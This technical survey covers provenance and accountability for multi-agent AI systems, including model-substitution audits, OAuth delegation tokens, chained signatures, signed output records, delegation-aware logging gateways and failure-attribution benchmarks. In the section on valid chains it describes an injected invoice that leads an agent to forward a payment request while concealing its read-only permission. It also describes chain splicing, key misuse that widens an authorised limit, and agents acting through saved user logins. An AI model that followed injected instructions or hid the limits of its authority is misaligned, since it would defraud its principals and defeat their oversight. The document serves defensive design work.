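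The company TokenRhythm Technologies tried to allow for these differences in *API-TAIL* (2026). With the threshold set high enough for honest hosts with unusual settings to pass, two older methods, including Gao's, caught none of the cases in which a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests. The company's own test first corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the responses that the named model would still be very unlikely to produce. When one of the main substitutes answered 10% of requests, the test caught it in 33% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and settings. Its false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. But in one setting, it never caught a 10% share of responses from the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

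That method requires the model's weights, the file of numbers that defines it, so it works only for open models. For closed ones, the customer must compare against the official service. Wu and colleagues did this with questions that the named models usually get right and cheaper models often get wrong. In simulations, they caught every case in which a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered a quarter of the requests. A model's closest relatives are the most natural substitutes but also the hardest to detect. When OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of the responses, they caught only 4% of cases.

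Agents often return tool calls instead of prose, so *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models pick in a set of standard situations. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models it was tested on.

### Token probabilities, recomputation and hardware attestation

Stronger checks need more information from the host. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some hosts return a few of these probabilities along with the text. A tester with the same weights can recalculate them and compare. Cai and colleagues consider this the best software check, sensitive enough to reveal compression. However, the probabilities vary slightly between types of GPU and versions of the serving software, and many hosts return few or none. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic returned none.

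Another approach is to run a sample of the same prompts through a trusted copy of the model and check whether it would have chosen the same tokens. *DiFR* (2025) allows for small numerical differences between machines, provided that host and tester use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Its basic version reliably detects a wrong configuration from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output and adds no communication overhead. That result applies to the whole batch, so it can't show whether the single response that gave 4,000 came from the expected model. A more sensitive version compares values from inside the model and can detect a problem from as little as one token, but the host has to supply those values.

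Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model is loaded without recomputing anything. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the host's staff can't alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares this with the published hash of the genuine model. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one GPU. Total output fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with a single request. The wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. These slowdowns are modest for a busy host, but the measurements don't cover large models that run across many GPUs.

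Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. The host has to offer attestation, and somebody has to publish a hash that customers trust, but the developer of a closed model may not want to publish one. Customers also have to trust the chip manufacturer. Attestation by the host does not stop a reseller from sending the request elsewhere or changing the response on its way back. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the reseller's forwarding software in a sealed environment too, so that the hardware can certify that the software passed the data on unmodified. That would not show what the host ran, so a customer who buys through a reseller would need both attestations, or a host that signs its responses.

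### Routing, fallback and undisclosed base models

Substitution can also be part of the service. *SEAR* (2026) describes routers that pick a model for each request by weighing cost against quality. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage their access keys, save money, fall back on another model when one is unavailable, and hide differences between hosts behind a single address. The single address makes it harder to find out later which host answered. Customers can sometimes limit the problem in advance. To get reliable reference data, *KBF* (2026), another fingerprinting study, fixed the provider for each model on the routing service OpenRouter and switched off fallback.

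The model sold under a given name can also change over time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of these were borderline results that could have changed by chance. The evidence of a change was stronger for one reseller, which had passed the first round but now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered correctly. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model. An audit a few weeks after an incident could easily test a different setup from the one that caused it.

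An accurate product name may not reveal which model the product was built on. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed the connection after a user noticed an identifier that mentioned Kimi. Customers who chose Composer 2 did get it, so this was not model substitution, and the checks above might not have revealed its origin. Cursor had trained the model further, which changed the weights, so their hash would no longer match Kimi's. A test of whether the endpoint served Composer 2 would have passed. Anyone tracing a fault that Composer 2 had inherited from Kimi would have had to rely on Cursor disclosing the connection or carelessly leaving Kimi's name in an identifier.

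### The last model in the wholesaler's chain

The wholesaler can't run any of these tests by itself, because it doesn't know who the reseller is. It would have to go through the research firm to reach the translation firm, which logged the model the reseller claimed to supply on the day of the order.

The translation firm has an account with the reseller, so it could test the claim for a few dollars at most. If the named model is open, the firm could send the German terms of sale several hundred times to both the reseller and a trusted copy, and count how often each turns "400,0" into 4,000. If the trusted copy never makes the mistake and the reseller's endpoint makes it in 5% of responses, the wholesaler would have good reason to suspect the reseller's service, but it wouldn't know whether the cause was another model, a compressed copy or reduced reasoning. It also couldn't tell whether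 the reseller or the host was at fault. Wu and colleagues point out that a response that has passed through several intermediaries may reveal a problem without showing which of them caused it.

If both give the right answer every time, the test clears the service as it runs now, but it doesn't show which model wrote the response that led to the order. For that, the wholesaler needs evidence from the day of the response, such as the host's log or an attestation that covers the request. The host may not have kept a log, and the translation firm would have had to arrange the attestation before it sent the text.

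## Delegation tokens: proving who authorised an agent

Many agents act through their user's own login, so every later log shows their actions as the user's. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes two further problems. The agent gets every permission its user has, and the company can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the user. The wholesaler's purchasing assistant only needs to place orders, but with the purchasing manager's login it could also change a supplier's bank details if the manager has permission to.

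A delegation token avoids these problems because it identifies the agent separately from its principal and can give the agent narrower permissions. The service that receives the token can check it before acting, and an investigator can read it afterwards.

### The token exchange standard

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a user give one online service limited access to another without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. An authorisation server checks who the user is and issues the calendar a token, which the airline accepts in place of a password.

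*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) added token exchange, which lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose service A has to call service C on behalf of user B. A sends the authorisation server a token that represents B and, optionally, one that represents A. It can also specify the service it needs to call and the permissions it needs. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token in one of two forms. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only B, so C cannot tell A and B apart. Under delegation, the token identifies both B, in the "sub" (subject) field, and A, in the "act" (actor) field.

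One "act" field can sit inside another, which produces a history of the chain. Suppose all the companies in the order example accept tokens from the wholesaler's authorisation server. The research agent would then show the translation tool a token like this one, slightly simplified:

```
{
  "iss": "wholesaler-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "translation-tool",
  "scope": "translate",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
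  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, "aud" the service that should accept the token, and "scope" the permissions. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, the research agent, and the inner one identifies the purchasing assistant, which acted earlier. A real token would also include an expiry time and the server's signature. A translation firm that kept this token would know that the request began with the wholesaler's purchasing manager, even though the firm has no contract with the wholesaler.

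The token's history would probably stop at the translation firm. The firm pays the reseller from its own account and so acts on its own behalf, which neither of Jones and colleagues' terms, delegation and impersonation, covers. It would have no reason to exchange the token again, and the reseller and the model host would see only the translation firm.

The standard also requires a service to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only". The translation tool may refuse a request because it comes from the research agent, but not because the purchasing assistant appears further back. The history is still useful to an investigator, but errors in it can easily go unnoticed because no access decision depends on it. It may also be missing altogether, because the authorisation server decides whether to issue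 a token with both identities.

A token can record a delegation that never happened. Darinor describes delegation chain splicing, an attack reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised intermediary submits a user's token from one job with an actor's token from another, and the authorisation server issues a correctly signed token for the false delegation. RFC 8693 includes an optional field, "may_act", that specifies who may act for the user, and a server that required it could reject some of these mismatches.

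### Attenuation and chained signatures

Attenuation is the rule that each hand-over may narrow permissions and never widen them. If P₀ is the set of permissions that the principal grants, P₁ the set after the first hand-over, and so on, then:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

The purchasing manager might let the assistant search, translate and order. The assistant then gives the research agent permission only to search and translate, and the research agent gives the translation tool permission only to translate. An attacker who took over the translation tool would hold a token that couldn't be used to order anything.

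Token exchange allows this narrowing but does not guarantee it. The program requests the permissions it wants and, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out, may receive more than an intermediary in the chain held. A careful authorisation server would refuse to grant the excess, but other companies have to trust that it did, because the token contains only the final permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that even properly narrowed permissions can be dangerous in combination. A token that permits reading documents and sending email does not stop an agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

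Chained signatures let an outsider check that permissions narrow as agents pass them on. Each participant adds a block stating what it is passing on and to whom, then signs it with a signature that ties it to the rest of the chain. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a verifier works backwards from the last hand-over to the first. At each one, it checks the delegator's signature, compares the permissions with those the delegator held at the time, and checks that nobody has revoked them. It then checks the signature on the original grant. If any check fails, the whole chain fails. The verifier repeats every check for each request, because somebody may have revoked a permission since the last one.

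A program can make the comparison only if everyone describes permissions in the same way, and Otsuka and colleagues note that services lack a shared vocabulary for them. If the research firm's token permits "search" and the translation firm's permits "web.read", a program cannot determine whether the second is narrower.

It also matters who holds the keys, as Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) showed with a simulated medical claim in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. A reimbursement client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent passed along a request with evidence of the original authorisation. A code computed with a shared secret key protected that evidence, and each agent signed its own requests with a private key. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including replayed requests and an impersonated sender. The remaining attack, which tested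 a single component, gave the hospital agent permission to approve reimbursements. The component accepted the change because it compared the order of the participants but not their permissions.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had the shared key. It raised the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code and signed the request with its own key. The request passed every check. Anyone with a shared key can change the authorisation it protects, so a verifier outside the group needs a signature that only the originator could have made.

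### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which is designed to connect each action in a delegation chain to a person's approval. Its token is a single file that travels with the task. The first part identifies the person and the session, sets an expiry time (24 hours by default) and records what the person approved. That record includes a plain-language statement of intent and can include a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of hand-overs. The issuer, who would be the wholesaler in the order example, signs this part.

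Each agent then adds a numbered entry, or hop, with its name, the time and a summary of its action. The signature on hop *n* covers everything before it:

signature *n* = Sign(issuer's first signature, hop 1, …, hop *n* − 1, hop *n*)

Changing hop 1 therefore invalidates the signatures on hop 1 and every later hop. But deleting the last hop leaves a shorter chain whose signatures are all still valid, so a valid chain may be incomplete.

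A verifier makes seven checks, in this order:

1. The protocol version is one it supports.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The issuer's signature on the first part is valid.
4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop's signature is valid.
6. The number of hops is within the maximum.
7. The session matches the current one.

The verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and the time, so it can do all this offline. It does not check whether the agents stayed within the approved limits, which Dalugoda leaves to other software. Dalugoda also accepts that the protocol can't detect a genuine hop whose summary misrepresents what the agent did.

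In version 0.1, every hop is signed with the issuer's key. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop's signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. This is a serious limitation when agents from different companies delegate to one another. The research firm would have to ask the wholesaler to sign each hop or hold the wholesaler's private key, which would let it forge the entire token. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in version 0.2.

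### The Agent Identity Protocol

Agents already sign with their own keys in the Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes. The protocol has two formats. The compact format is an ordinary signed token for a single hand-over, with the agent's name, its permissions, a spending ceiling and an expiry time. An agent that needs to delegate further requires a new token in the chained format, which consists of blocks. In the order example, with invented limits, the blocks for the translation would look like this:

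| Block | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Wholesaler | Assistant may search, translate and order; ceiling $1,000; at most three hand-overs |
| Delegation | Purchasing assistant | Research agent may search and translate; ceiling $1; purpose "find minimum order" |
| Delegation | Research agent | Translation tool may translate; ceiling $0.10; purpose "translate terms of sale" |
| Completion | Translation tool | Hash of the translation; cost $0.02; status "completed" |

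A verifier rejects any delegation block that adds a permission, raises the ceiling or extends the expiry time. It can find an established agent's public key in a file on the operator's website. A short-lived sub-agent can use its public key as its identity, so it doesn't need a website. The ceilings apply to each token separately, so an agent that gives ten sub-agents a ceiling of $1 each has authorised up to $10. Other software has to track the total.

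The completion block is optional and, by default, only a signed self-report. The delegator or an outside checker can verify the result and sign as well, though version 1 doesn't require this. In the example, the translation tool would sign the hash of a text containing "4,000" and report success. The signature would not have prevented the order, but it would later tie the wrong figure to the translation firm's key if somebody had kept the text.

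Prakash simulated six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token failed to stop two of the six kinds, exceeding the maximum number of hand-overs and leaving the purpose blank. The repeats add little, since a verifier given the same kind of faulty token should reach the same decision each time. The purpose check is also easy to pass, because it accepts any text.

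These designs add little delay, according to their authors' figures.

| Design | Size | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP, compact | 356 bytes | 0.05 to 0.19 ms to verify | 1,000 runs |
| AIP, chained, five hand-overs | 2,196 to 2,448 bytes | 0.45 to 0.75 ms to verify | 100 runs |
| HDP, ten hops | 4 to 8 KB | Under 2 ms to verify | Stated without a described test |
| Prototype by Donno and colleagues | 3,870 bytes, including the message | 5.1 ms for all security processing | 100 runs |

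The ranges for AIP reflect two programming languages. Each extra hand-over adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a trial with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, less than 0.1% of the total. Prakash ran this trial only ten times, with the protocol's software on a single machine, so the result is weak evidence about delays between companies. Still, a few milliseconds hardly matter when each model call takes a second or more. Companies will probably spend much more effort on issuing keys, keeping them secret and persuading their suppliers to check them.

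### What a valid chain proves

A valid chain of individually signed blocks shows that each key holder authorised the next one within the stated limits, but not which model used each key. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current credentials authenticate something that carries an agent's identity, such as a certificate, and not the model's weights or instructions. The research firm could therefore switch models and keep signing with the same key. Otsuka and colleagues describe one proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. The translation firm has no model of its own to hash, so it would still need tests or hardware attestations that can check what a reseller supplies.

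A valid chain also doesn't show that an instruction matched what the principal wanted. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains hidden text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Attenuation would have prevented this payment, because the sub-agent could not have received more than read-only access. It wouldn't prevent a mistaken action that the sub-agent's permissions allow.

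Whether the valve order goes through depends on the assistant's spending limit. Suppose valves cost $2 each, so that 400 cost $800 and 4,000 cost $8,000. If the limit is $1,000 and the manufacturer checks the price against it, the manufacturer refuses the order for 4,000. If the limit is $10,000, the order goes through, and every authorisation behind it is valid. A tight limit can therefore reduce the harm from a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed, but somebody has to choose the limit. South and colleagues suggest letting users describe limits in plain language, having a model translate them into exact rules, and asking the user to approve the result. They consider plain-language limits too unreliable on their own, and warn that users who face frequent approval requests start granting them without reading.

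An agent may also have used a helper that never appears in the chain. If the research agent had pasted the German terms into another chatbot through the research firm's own account, it would not have needed a delegation token, and no block would record the hand-over. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) discusses a related case, in which an agent holds a valid token that passes every check but acts through its user's saved login instead. Reece therefore recommends that verifiers report only that the delegation they saw was valid, never that it governed the action. To rule out use of the login, the operator has to keep credentials other than the token away from the agent, and services have to refuse them when an agent uses them, which requires recognising an agent that has logged in as its user.

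### Whether existing standards are enough

South and colleagues argue for building on OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard based on OAuth. Software for it already handles renewal and revocation, which a new system would have to recreate. They propose using three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token that a user gets when logging in. The second is an agent-ID token that describes the agent, which can include its capabilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and limits what the agent may do. Darinor similarly argues that the necessary standards are stable and that companies only have to put them together. On this view, a company that waits for new standards is choosing to let its agents impersonate its staff in the meantime.

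This is convincing within a single company, because one authorisation server handles every exchange, so it can refuse to widen permissions and can record each actor. Nested "act" fields can also hold a record of the original chain, so Prakash goes too far in writing that token exchange leaves none.

Reece argues that existing mechanisms are not enough when agents work across companies. These mechanisms generally assume that the two sides share an authorisation server or have made arrangements in advance, but a service may receive a request from the agent of a company it has never dealt with. Asking that company to confirm each token would add delay, make the service depend on another company's server, and reveal to the company every time and place its agent used its authority. Reece therefore wants services to be able to verify a delegation chain with information they already hold.

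However, offline verification makes permission harder to withdraw. A service that relies on a stored list of revoked tokens may accept a token that the principal revoked ten minutes ago. Reece addresses this with a maximum age for the list, after which the service must refuse requests. Another of the draft's ten requirements covers actions that need a person's approval at the moment they happen, such as large payments. The delegated authority must include this condition, and no agent along the chain may remove it.

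No token format can prove by itself that a key belongs to a particular company. Someone has to link the key to the company the first time, as Reece acknowledges, although later dealings can build on that link. MJ Rathbun's operator could have generated a key, signed a valid chain for the agent and remained anonymous. Scott Shambaugh would have learned that the same key holder was behind each action, but not who that was.

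The two positions overlap, because several of the new proposals extend OAuth. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write the "act" field in different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, sets out six ways to preserve and check a chain over successive exchanges. Some of these disclose only part of the chain. A translation firm that wants to hide its reseller might accept such a scheme, but the wholesaler would then lack the part of the chain that matters most.

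In the order example, each company has a contract with its neighbour, and neighbours could agree to accept each other's tokens under the existing standards. The companies need something new when the wholesaler wants to check a hand-over between two other companies, or when the manufacturer receives its first order from an unfamiliar agent.

### What companies can use in late 2026

When the token exchange standard came out in 2020, Mike Jones, who co-wrote it, reported in *The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange specification is now RFC 8693* that Box, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and many others were already using the pattern in production. Darinor lists more recent additions for agents. Since June 2025, the MCP specification has required servers to reject tokens issued for a different service, which stops a tool from passing a user's token on to someone else. In 2026, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID added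 a form of token exchange that identifies the agent as a separate actor, and Anthropic's Claude Platform began to let agents use short-lived tokens instead of stored keys to prove where they run.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer cloud access controls for agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, these can restrict which kinds of tools or services an agent uses. But the agent's credential does not show which user's task justified a call, and the service being called doesn't receive the limits that user set.

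Actual use lags behind what is available. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that none of them authenticated their callers. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, in which only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Designs for longer chains remain drafts. HDP and AIP both have public code, but Prakash has not yet deployed AIP in a production system with real users. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. These drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. The proposals by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues are Internet-Drafts too, and Reece's sets out requirements without specifying a solution. Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement among such proposals as a shared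 intuition in a small number of early sources, not a settled consensus.

The wholesaler could use products already on sale to give its purchasing assistant its own identity and restrict what the assistant may do. But it could verify what the research agent passed to the translation tool only if both of the other firms adopted the same draft.

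## Logs and signed records: reconstructing a chain afterwards

A delegation token shows what an agent had permission to do. An investigator also needs to know what the agent did with that permission, and usually has to work it out from logs weeks or months later. Two systems published in 2026 are designed to make those logs easier to join. One labels every action with the delegation it belongs to, and the other has each company sign the outputs it releases. Both add very little delay. But even with a complete log, people can still disagree about which step caused a failure, and complete logs are rare for practical and ethical reasons.

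### Why the order of events cannot settle who authorised an action

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing assistant has two jobs at once. At 10:00 the purchasing manager asks it to reorder valves, and at 10:01 an accounts clerk asks it to review what the company pays its suppliers. The log then shows four actions.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Read the valve price list |
| 10:03 | Read last year's orders |
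| 10:04 | Read the supplier contracts |
| 10:05 | Email the price list to an outside address |

The email came after both requests, so its position in the log doesn't show whose authority the assistant was using. Each of the four actions could belong to either job, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the log, and all 16 would have left the same entries. An investigator might guess that the contracts belong to the clerk's review, but the price list is relevant to both jobs.

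Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove the general case. They write E for the set of events, R_causal for the record of which event triggered which, and R_auth for the assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log keeps the events, their attributes (such as the time and the account) and their causes, and drops the assignment:

F(E, R_causal, attributes, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attributes)

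Two different assignments therefore produce the same log, so nobody can tell for certain from the log which one is right, though an investigator may still be able to make a good guess. The proof is short because the conclusion is almost contained in the assumption that the log omits the delegation. Mishra and Sharad's small example doesn't work, because its two supposedly different assignments put the same three events in the same group, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

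Trace identifiers don't show which delegation authorized an action, because they link operations by cause. An agent that retries a failed search may start a new trace under the same delegation, and one trace can cover several delegations if an agent passes part of the task to a sub-agent with narrower permissions.

### A gateway that labels each action

Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk, propose recording the delegation whenever an agent acts. In their design, a gateway program sits between an agent and its tools. When a principal delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier for that delegation, ties it to the principal's authenticated account, and attaches it to every tool call the agent makes under the delegation. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the gateway records the new delegation's parent, so an investigator can later collect everything that descends from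 the original request. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into four common verbs (read, write, share and invoke). If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound to distinguish it from a gap in the log.

With this gateway, the 10:05 email would carry the identifier of one of the two jobs. But the gateway does not read prompts or documents. In the order example, it could show that the research agent called a translation tool, but not that the tool returned 4,000. It also can't distinguish an action the principal wanted from one triggered by hidden text in a document, because both happen under the same delegation.

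To see how badly existing methods do without such labels, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents and tried to regroup the events in three ways. The first used only trace identifiers, the second grouped events that occurred within a window of five seconds to two minutes, and the third combined traces, times, users, agents and tools, roughly as security teams do now. The table shows each method's recall, the share of a delegation's events that it found, for the median delegation, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

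| Workflow | Trace only | Time window | Combination | Disconnected pieces per delegation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel searches in several tools | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) | 35 |
| Agent with sub-agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 1 |
| Repeated attempts and retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) | 55 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text attributes the 79% to the combined method instead, so either the table or the text is wrong.

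The combined method scored 100% on recall, but recall doesn't penalise a method for adding events from other people's delegations, so putting the whole log into one group would score the same. The number of groupings that fit the evidence is a more informative measure. For the combined method, the median ranged from 1,107 to 107,718 depending on the workflow. With the gateway, there was exactly one grouping, and recall was 100%. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this is true by construction, since the gateway's own labels were the answer key. It also holds only for calls that pass through the gateway, about 80% of calls in the simulation.

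The labels add little storage or delay. In a smaller trial with real tool calls, the average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and 95% of calls took at most 0.29 ms longer. An investigator's typical questions needed one to three operations on the data instead of five to 14. The main weakness is that the gateway logs only the calls that pass through it. If an agent reaches a service by another route, the log has no record of it. The wholesaler's gateway would record the call to the research firm but nothing that happened beyond it.

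### Signing outputs and linking them to the parent task

Different companies may not share a gateway. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that each company produce evidence that outsiders can check without access to its systems. When an agent releases an output, the operator's software computes a hash of it and signs a record containing the hash, the operator's name, the time, an expiry time and a reference to the parent task. Anyone who later has the text can recompute the hash and check which operator released exactly that text.

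An agent that has followed a hidden instruction can still produce a harmful output, but it can't alter the record of that output because it never holds the signing key. In the Agent Identity Protocol's completion block, by contrast, the agent can sign its own result.

Each record also has to show which task it came from. Liu and Yu compare three ways of linking it to its ancestors:

- In a signed linked list, the operator that receives the task puts a hash of the parent's record into its own record and signs the whole.
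- In a Merkle chain, it includes a single hash that summarises all the earlier records, arranged as a tree. Somebody could then prove that one earlier record belongs to the chain without showing the others, although Liu and Yu did not test this use.
- In a co-signed graph, the operator that hands over the task and the operator that receives it both sign the same description of the hand-over.

If every key is safe, all three designs reveal whether someone has removed a record, altered it or moved it to another chain. Each record also includes its depth in the chain, so a path that is missing its beginning fails the check.

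The designs differ in what a thief can do with a stolen key. Suppose a thief takes the translation firm's key and signs a record stating that the wholesaler's main competitor ordered the translation. In a linked list or a Merkle chain, the thief can compute the right hash from the competitor's record, which isn't secret, so the competitor doesn't have to agree. In the co-signed graph, the false record is invalid without the competitor's signature.

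| | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs a hand-over between companies | Receiver | Receiver | Both |
| Stolen receiver's key, false parent | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Stolen key, operator's own later records rewritten | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Both companies' keys stolen, or both lie | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Time to check ancestry at depth five | 0.024 ms | 0.073 ms | 0.499 ms |

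The paper's abstract gives the same figures as times per hand-over. If so, checking five hand-overs in the slowest design would still take only about 2.5 ms.

Liu and Yu fed their verifiers 27,000 altered chains, and the verifiers rejected every one. They point out that this shows the software follows its own rules but is little evidence about attacks they didn't think of. They also ran a live test in which one agent found another through its A2A agent card, the second agent called an MCP tool, and a small Llama model wrote the answer. The average task took 771 ms without evidence, 826 ms with the linked list and 813 ms with co-signing. Co-signing involves more work than the linked list, so its lower average over 30 tasks per condition is partly chance. On servers in three Amazon data-centre zones, creating the co-signed evidence took 3.7 ms on average, and checking it took 5.0 ms.

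Besides taking time, co-signing requires the company handing over the task to be online. If that company refuses or fails to respond, the delegation doesn't happen. The design also relies on a registry that admits only genuine operators. If anyone could enrol, an invented company's signature would look as valid as a real one's.

In the order example, the translation firm's signature would tie it to the text containing 4,000, and the research firm, having co-signed, could not deny using that translation tool. Extending the evidence to the model host would be harder. The reseller would have to co-sign with both the translation firm and the host, and because a verifier checks the complete path, the translation firm would learn which host the reseller buys from. None of the signatures would show which model the host ran.

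### A shared vocabulary for provenance

Records from different companies are easier to combine if they describe events in the same terms. The W3C published a general vocabulary for this, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing such as a document or a figure, an activity is something that happens over time, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity. Standard relations connect them, so part of the order example might look like this, in simplified form:

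```
translation       wasDerivedFrom     German terms
translation       wasGeneratedBy     translating
translating       wasAssociatedWith  translation tool
translation tool  actedOnBehalfOf    research agent
```

The top line traces the figure of 4,000 towards its source, while the bottom line traces authority, so PROV can hold both separately in one record. PROV's definition of delegation leaves the delegating party with some responsibility for the result, but PROV doesn't specify how much.

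Mishra and Sharad accept that their format could be a specialised version of PROV, but argue that PROV alone is not enough because it does not specify who may create a delegation identifier, how to tie it to an authenticated principal, or how to mark actions that nobody recorded. A PROV statement is also only as reliable as whoever wrote it. If the research agent's operator had left out the last line above, the rest would still be valid PROV.

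### Finding the faulty step in a complete log

Even if all five companies had kept perfect records and shared them, somebody would still have to read them and decide which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. It introduced Who&When, a collection of logs from failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

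The models read the logs in one of three ways: all at once, step by step until they found an error, or by repeatedly halving the log and choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once was better for finding the agent, but going step by step was better for finding the step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the strongest reasoning models of the time, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

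Better procedures helped considerably. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had a model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Accuracy in identifying the exact step that caused the failure rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on systems assembled by an algorithm, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on systems designed by hand. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and models from late 2026 would probably do better.

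Better models would not end every dispute, because the answer key itself rests on judgement. Someone has to judge whether correcting a mistake would have saved the task, since the corrected run never took place. Choosing the earliest such mistake is a convention, and it affects who gets the blame. In the order example, the Who&When rule picks the translation error because it came first. The translation firm could accept every entry in the log and still argue that the purchasing assistant's failure to check the quantity mattered more.

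The benchmark also attributes each failure to a single culprit, so it doesn't cover the case Reid and colleagues describe, in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm.

### The AUDIT proposal

The gateway and the signed outputs are separate designs with different formats. In May 2026, Kühlewind of Ericsson asked the IETF to consider a common standard for records that pass between companies (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The other proponents were Henk Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle.

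*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) sets out the technical plan. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund. The plan calls for four kinds of record.

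| Record | What it holds | In the order example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals | The manager asks for the smallest quantity |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, where it took effect | The web shop receives an order for 4,000 valves |
| Delegation | Who passed which authority to whom, with limits | The research agent lets a tool translate the terms |
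| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions | The manager raises or lowers the spending limit |

The last kind would have helped with the procurement agent whose buyer lowered its spending limit mid-negotiation, because the sequence of changes shows which limit applied at any moment. All four share an identifier so that an auditor can join them.

Each participant records its own part. A service records the request as it received it, so an auditor can compare that record with the agent's account. Companies can also attach attestations to the records or register them in a transparency log, a public or shared list that companies can add to but not delete from. The log issues a receipt for each record, so the record's author can't later deny or rewrite it.

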